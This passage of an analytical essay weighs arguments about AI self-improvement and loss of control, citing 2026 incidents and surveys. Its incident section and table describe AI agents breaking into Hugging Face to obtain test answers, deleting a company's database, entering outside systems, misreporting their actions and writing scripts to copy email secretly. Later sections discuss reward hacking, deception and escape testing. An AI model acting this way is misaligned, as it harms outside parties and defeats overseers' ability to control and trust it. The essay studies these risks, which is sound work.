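The model's largest omission is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers but bought no more chips, most of the new researchers might be left waiting for chips to run their experiments.

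How much this matters depends on whether better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. If they can, intelligence substitutes for chips and the loop continues. Otherwise the supply of chips limits the pace of improvement. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this in an earlier study of how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, and even these answers would be better evidence than anyone has now.

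Small experiments may also be a poor substitute for large ones. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If that pattern holds, researchers might need ever larger training runs to benefit from their discoveries.

Any part of the work that AI can't speed up would limit how much faster the whole could get. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs on chips, and then stalls on harder parts, such as the basic design of the model. Some of the easy parts also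 have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

Physical limits are further off but certain. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, according to Thorstad, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that resources could run out, as they do in most natural feedback loops, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who uses physics to rule out superintelligence, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that improvement would be fast, because a company can run short of chips or electricity next year, long before it reaches any physical limit. Local opposition can also create such shortages. Cunningham and colleagues report that it got at least 20 American data-centre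 projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Revenue could ease some of these limits, because better AI earns more money to buy the chips and data that make the next AI better. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this economic loop and a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps the others, can together offset diminishing returns to ideas. So a software loop too weak to sustain itself might still be part of a larger loop that can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger loops to be slower, which is plausible because they depend on building factories and power stations.

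Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. I think this objection is weaker than his others.

But the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points multiplies the expected ratio of wins to losses by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that his argument has the same problem, since it can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. The growth model avoids most of this problem because it needs only an estimate of how much a better system speeds up the research that produces the next one.

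### What AI contributed to AI research by 2026

Most of the evidence on that question comes from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of their figures:

- Anthropic's researchers estimated that they were about four times as productive with Claude, according to the document that the company published in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
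- When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research made by people and by Claude, Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

All four are self-reported, and none directly measures the pace of AI progress. Extra lines of code may add little, and a 100-fold rise can start from almost nothing. People also judge their own productivity badly. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though they believed they were working faster. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. The comparison of research decisions is the most interesting of the four, because many researchers expected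 judgement to be harder for AI than coding.

Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and multiplied three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software efficiency

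Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. The first is assumed to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, based on Epoch's data. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

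To see how close AI companies were to a self-sustaining acceleration, they took Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and assumed that AI had given no benefit in February 2025. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since then, so the gain was about 9% a point. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be strengthening. In the growth model, this gives a k of about −0.4, assuming simply that twice the research effort yields twice the improvements.

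The true figure could easily be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also speeds up less than the human tasks within it, because it depends on computing power too.

The gain per point could also be higher now, because 9% is an average over more than a year. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those 16 points, for example, the recent gain would have been about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7% and makes k slightly positive. Research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is good evidence that a strong runaway is not already under way, but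 it provides little evidence about 2027 or 2028.

In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better software, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These forecasts are partly compatible, since a system could build its successor without making progress three times faster. Anthropic said in 2026 that self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (Der Spiegel, 2026).

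#### What researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the models behind most of the figures above existed. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

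Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student explained that even experts struggle to recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so a model has little to learn from. A researcher at a leading AI company thought that once models could judge their own answers, human time would no longer limit progress. If the student is right, AI will speed up experiments but still depend on people to choose them.

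Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies. Academics have their own incentives, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

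The numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and recruited others through personal recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which mostly concern the same two unknowns as the growth model: the supply of computing power and the quality of AI's research judgement.

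### Whether slow adoption would hold AI back

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt runaway self-improvement for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own speed. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

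The history of technology supports them on slow adoption. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, and self-driving cars took decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, which would mean that slow adoption also slows invention.

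That last step matters most for self-improvement, and it holds for some skills more than others. An AI system has to drive on real roads to learn to drive, but a company can test a better training algorithm on its own computers, so AI can speed up AI research without being used outside the company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and its own algorithms, where answers are easy to check, and slowly at messier work. Slow adoption would still matter indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

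There is a similar answer to the charge that the argument is incoherent because no single thing called intelligence exists. Chalmers anticipated this and restated his argument so that it requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. He admits that how closely abilities are linked is an open question. A machine could become superhuman at designing algorithms but remain mediocre at diplomacy. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but it would not produce the all-round superintelligence of the popular forecast.

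The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will prove wrong any estimate of what AI cannot do. This mostly restates the disagreement. Past rates of adoption may be a poor guide if k is well above zero and chips are plentiful, but otherwise they remain the best guide available.

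In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so society can limit its effects at that stage even if AI starts to improve itself. This is sound for many risks. A hospital, for example, can refuse to use a system however fast its successors arrive. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came out of a test environment, and nobody had deployed them for that purpose. The public may also never get the chance to refuse the systems most likely to improve themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

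## What it would mean for AI to be uncontrollable

The forecast's third premise is that humans could not control a superintelligent machine. But people use the word "uncontrollable" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to humans permanently losing power.

### Four degrees of control failure

Four different things go by the same name:

- Disobedience: a system does something other than what its user or developer told it to do, but stays within the scope that people gave it.
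- Overreach: a system acts outside its permitted scope, and people can stop it once they notice.
- Costly loss of control: people could stop the system, but only at a price they would hardly accept, such as shutting down much of the internet.
- Permanent loss of control: nobody can stop the system at any price.

The strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use covers only costly and permanent cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole incident-response scheme on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible".

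The four degrees measure how hard it is to regain control, not how much damage a system does. A program that wiped a hospital's records in a second and then stopped would do severe damage, but nobody would have to regain control of it. Stix and colleagues therefore rate cases on both severity and persistence, in a scheme summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They call a minor, short-lived case a deviation, a severe but short-lived one a bounded loss of control, and a severe and lasting one a strict loss of control.

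*Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that AI could disrupt human affairs so badly that people lose control without any AI gaining it.

Public statements about loss of control often differ because they use different definitions. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel defines it as the point where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Overreach could meet that definition for as long as it lasts. In November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Computer Weekly reported that Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that AI systems were not yet capable of causing loss-of-control scenarios. The summer's incidents happened between the two statements, but Russell was also using a weaker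 definition.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

This incident was overreach on the scale above, and the known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the intruder obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models. Russell said the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its services.

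Other developers had similar cases. Hindustan Times describes four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which its models mistakenly had internet access during tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* adds a case from Google. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from ordinary commercial use. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* covers two later cases at OpenAI.

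| System and setting | Outcome | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, test | Entered an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed | Overreach |
| Claude Opus 4.7, test | Downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records | Overreach |
| Anthropic research model, test | Compromised unrelated accounts, then backed off | Overreach |
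| Claude Mythos 5, test | Published malicious software that real systems installed | Overreach |
| Gemini model, test | Entered the systems of three real companies | Overreach |
| Coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, commercial use | Deleted the working database of PocketOS, a small software company | Overreach |
| OpenAI research model, training | Reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline | Overreach |
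| OpenAI agent, autumn 2026 | Wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, but never ran them | Disobedience |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, internal tests | Misreported its actions and went ahead without permission | Disobedience and overreach |

Tribune Online also lists an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and an Anthropic model that sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

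None of these cases meets Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people could regain control at a bearable cost. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a costly loss of control. He said that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People might eventually clear such a network, but only at great expense. Nothing on that scale has happened.

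Incident counts can also mislead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. At that rate, "loss of control" must include many minor cases. More people were also using AI agents and looking for such incidents, so the count could have risen even if each agent behaved as well as before.

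People sometimes see rogue AI where there is none. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact believed superintelligence might be responsible. The investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### Early loss of control, or poor security?

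Experts agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but disagree about what this shows. Some, including Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, see it as a warning about the agents themselves. He says in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the break-in showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was "definitely rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that it had developed malicious goals of its own.

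Others blame OpenAI. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that the agent did what OpenAI asked and found a way to cheat. OpenAI had loosened the model's usual safeguards for the test, and Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that the company had not isolated or monitored the agent particularly well. The security company Bitdefender argues that OpenAI had failed to put adequate safety measures in place for the agents to break through. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports that the attack was slow enough for someone to have stopped it, and attributes it to "a human failing to control the AI agents".

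These two readings are compatible. The break-in required both an environment the agents could leave and agents that would attack another company once outside it. Better isolation would have prevented it, but poor isolation doesn't explain why the agents attacked an outside company. Hobbhahn pointed out that hacking a company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that companies had run such tests for years, but that the models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. If he is right, security that was good enough for last year's models may be inadequate for this year's, and developers will have to improve it as fast as the models improve.

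Some of the other cases fit the security reading better. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's. It seems to have carried out its assignment against the wrong company, which is stronger evidence of a badly designed test than of a bad goal. A badly designed test cannot explain the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent was doing ordinary work for a customer.

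### The misalignment argument

Overreach can become a permanent loss of control only if a system can defeat attempts to stop it and has a reason to try. A superintelligent system would have the ability. The misalignment argument is a three-step attempt to show that it would also have a reason.

The argument begins with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, then becoming more intelligent makes a system better at achieving its goals without changing them.

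In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell says she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But a system could understand those values perfectly without adopting them, just as a good con artist understands honesty without being honest.

In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that an intelligence explosion requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. They consider the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of pursuing a given goal. A machine with general intelligence might therefore reject a foolish goal. A defender can answer that the machine would have to judge any new goal by the goals it already has, so reflection need not lead it towards human ones.

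Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that a superintelligent machine could have terrible goals. Developers train models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, which should make some goals much more likely than others.

The next step in the argument is that most goals give a system reason to keep running, gain resources and protect its goal from change. This is most convincing for open-ended goals. A machine that has to make as much money as possible can always use another data centre, but one that has to book a flight by noon gains little from owning one, and has no reason to keep running once the flight is booked. The Hugging Face case partly supports this step. The agents had an ordinary goal, a good test result, and took something that did not belong to them because it would help. Hindustan Times also reports that researchers working with ROME, an agent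 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, said in December 2025 that it had attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. That looks like gathering resources, though it doesn't show that the mining served any further goal.

Finally, training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. Developers reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. The agent that learned to go to a coin's usual place instead of to the coin is a small example. Training can also have side effects. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions led the agent to write the email-copying scripts.

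The argument depends heavily on this last step. If training reliably produced the intended goals, it wouldn't matter that other goals were possible, and the system's reasons to keep running would serve its developers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

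#### How strong the experimental evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations. The verdict is not an estimate of probability.

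The verdict was the same for six of the properties: strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure), self-preservation, persuasion, agency and the pursuit of wrongly learned goals. The evidence for deception was the broadest, with seven assessments. The only two studies of autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, disagreed. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

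Those two weak results are important because a system that resists shutdown would probably need to know that someone can shut it down, and would benefit greatly from having copies elsewhere. But the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. None of the studies did well on real-world validity, and responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. The incidents of 2026 fill part of that gap, since they had real victims. But they were not experiments, so they can't show whether an agent had a lasting goal or just followed a bad plan for one task.

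### Whether developers can correct misalignment

There is some evidence that training can make AI models less likely to act covertly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding or misreporting what they had done. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers warned that the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

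One study in the 2026 review found that models that had learned simple ways to game a score sometimes went on to tamper with the reward itself. This was rare, but standard countermeasures did not eliminate it. GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, so an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

The problems with Astra also suggest why this is hard. According to Mint, OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became difficult. The company had to choose between making a model more persistent and making sure it did not take unauthorised steps. The two are not strictly incompatible, since a good employee manages both, but a training method that rewards finished tasks can easily make a model more persistent and less restrained.

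Other safeguards may still keep a misaligned system under control. OpenAI's response times give some evidence that such safeguards can improve. In July the company noticed unusual activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. On 20 September, when a research model in training reached the internet, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The comparison is rough because the cases differ in scale. Neither case involved a superintelligent system, and they give little evidence about one that could predict how its developers would respond.

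### Arguments that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim than the misalignment argument does. He thinks people could not control a superintelligent machine even if they did everything right.

As part of his case, Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a machine follows orders literally. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under aligned control, it works out what the person probably wants, and under delegated control, it acts without waiting for orders, doing what it predicts people would approve of. Literal obedience is dangerous because an order may not match what the person wants, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, so developers have to let the machine interpret. But the more it interprets, the less its behaviour depends on the order. Yampolskiy concludes that developers must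 trade safety against control.

He also points out, correctly, that no machine could fully obey the order "Disobey me". This limit doesn't matter much, since people consider calculators controllable even though they can't divide by zero.

Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability is more serious. He argues that people can't always predict exactly what a more intelligent machine will do. If they could, they could match its performance by doing the same, and the machine would not be more intelligent than they are. He also argues that people can't reliably control what they can't predict.

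The weak point is the step from being unable to predict a system to being unable to control it. Control requires people to predict the limits of a system's behaviour, which they can often do without predicting each action. A weak chess player can't predict a chess engine's next move, for example, but knows it will be legal. Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules limit the engine to a known set of moves. Nobody has a complete list of what an agent with internet access can do. The attack on Hugging Face surprised people largely because the agents seem to have picked the target themselves.

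#### The computability result

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues tried to put the matter on a mathematical footing. They asked whether anyone could write a checker that takes any program at all and always gives the right answer about whether running it would harm people. They proved that nobody can. The proof goes roughly as follows:

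1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program Q that only calculates. Write a new program that runs Q and, if Q ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if Q finishes, and does no harm if Q runs forever.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether Q ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. So the checker cannot exist.

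Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence because such a machine could run any program, so a perfect safeguard would have to classify every program correctly.

The proof is sound, though it covers less than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that works for *every* program, but it doesn't prevent engineers from designing a particular system so that they can check it. They have done this for some critical software, such as seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification requires. A checker can also reject any program it can't prove safe. It would turn away many harmless programs, but it wouldn't have to solve Turing's problem. The same mathematics shows that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will delete your files, and people still use computers safely most of the time.

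Today's AI systems are nothing like seL4. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" as a specification precise enough for a proof. Someone might solve these problems or avoid them with a different design, so they are reasons to think that a guarantee of control is far off, not that it is impossible.

### Whether humans could step in before it is too late

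Many critics think people would have plenty of chances to prevent a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could refuse at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the prospect of a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and chips. Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried about AI.

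Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after superintelligence are weak. A machine much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money, gain access to weapons nobody had given it and prepare for attempts to shut it down. The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent it. New abilities are hard to predict, experts disagree about the danger, and companies compete. When the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, no leading AI company joined.

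The reply about the later checkpoints partly follows from the definition, because a machine that is better than people at virtually everything is also better at evading them. Whether people face such a machine without warning depends on how fast AI improves itself. If progress is slow, many intermediate systems will come first, and some will fail visibly while people can still stop them. The checkpoints argument is therefore much stronger if the premise of runaway self-improvement is false.

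OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 test the argument, at least for systems below superintelligence. After the incident on 20 September, the company stopped training its most capable models and restricted their use. Around the same time, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. So a leading company recognised a problem and held back a valuable product, which the failed pause of 2023 gave little reason to expect.

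But OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, only 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The pause let it find and repair previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified the repairs.

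Shelving a release also does nothing about models still inside the company, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that got online in September. The declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway announced in September has the same limitation, since it calls for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to less careful rivals, and that governments face similar pressure from other countries. Unlike the voluntary approach, a legal requirement would at least hold back every company it covers.

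The autumn's decisions therefore support a modest version of the checkpoints argument, that people can notice failures and act on them while systems are weak enough to stop. It is still unknown whether people would stop for years if rivals were close behind and the evidence was ambiguous.

### Whether the danger is people, not machines

WeLiveSecurity's remark about a human failure points to a different objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy, short-sighted or malicious. Society already has good reasons to restrain such behaviour, and doing so would also prevent any AI catastrophe. There is therefore little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

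At least one regulator holds a version of this view. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. This is a sensible rule about responsibility, because "the AI did it" would otherwise become a convenient excuse. But a company can be fully responsible for a system that it can't control, just as a tiger's owner is still responsible after the tiger escapes.

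Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing ordinary human failings would prevent many serious risks, but they find the conclusion too strong. Several researchers might each behave reasonably, and their work could still become dangerous when someone combines it. A defender could call this lack of coordination a human failing too, but if every possible disaster counts as one, the claim becomes trivial and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough to use that chance.

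They also argue that preventing the relevant human errors may require research into extreme scenarios. For example, OpenAI's September incident began with a configuration error, an ordinary human mistake. To find similar mistakes, the company had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found weaknesses that staff had not known about, which the company could not have corrected just by telling its engineers to be more careful.

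## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

People who work on AI often sum up the danger in one number, p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine it. Published guesses range from under 0.1% to more than 90%. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

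### What the number means

When a researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI, the number is a degree of belief. It means roughly that extinction would surprise her as much as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. A car insurer can say that 5% of young drivers will have an accident this year because it has records of many young drivers, but nobody has records of civilisations that built advanced AI.

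In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

### Which outcome, and by when

Existential risk in the broad sense covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. A very large loss of life may involve neither, because the survivors could rebuild. The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, so it would count in a forecast of mass death but not of extinction.

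Many surveys combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question. AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) later used the same question with AI models. The answers don't show how much of the probability is for extinction. One safety specialist who answered a similar question in February 2026 put extinction below 10%, but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

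People easily confuse the outcomes that these estimates cover. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the AI Impacts median as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The word "catastrophe" is even less precise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples.

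The time limit matters just as much. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% in every decade. Over seven decades it comes to:

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

A 10% risk by the end of the century, spread evenly over seven decades, is only about 1.5% a decade, so it can be a very different level of danger from a 10% risk within ten years. Converting one estimate into the other requires knowing how the risk changes over time. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2030s, for example, may think that most of the danger falls in that decade.

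### The estimates

In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 round. The mean in the later round was 18.3%, according to Portfolio, above the median because a minority gave much higher answers. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts asked, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median's doubling from 5% to 10% probably exaggerates the change in opinion. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, already gave a probability of at least 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group changes its mind.

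The LEAP panel considered a narrower event, in which AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate medians for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the experts put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, they put it at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

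The 10% figure is therefore conditional, and an overall figure depends on how likely each scenario is. For illustration, someone who gives the rapid scenario 25% and the slow one 75%, and ignores everything in between, would get:

25% × 10% + 75% × 2% = 4%

Panelists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become a catastrophe, and some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. They thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%.

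In the February 2026 survey, taken before a summit on AI safety and existential risk, 59 leading figures in those fields estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also include other causes.

Individual researchers have given some of the highest figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three of them, from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton's figure is 10% to 20% within 30 years,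 according to JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* (2026). The newsletter says he lowered it from about 50%, but the earlier estimate was for AI "taking over", which may be a different event.

Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the probability at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

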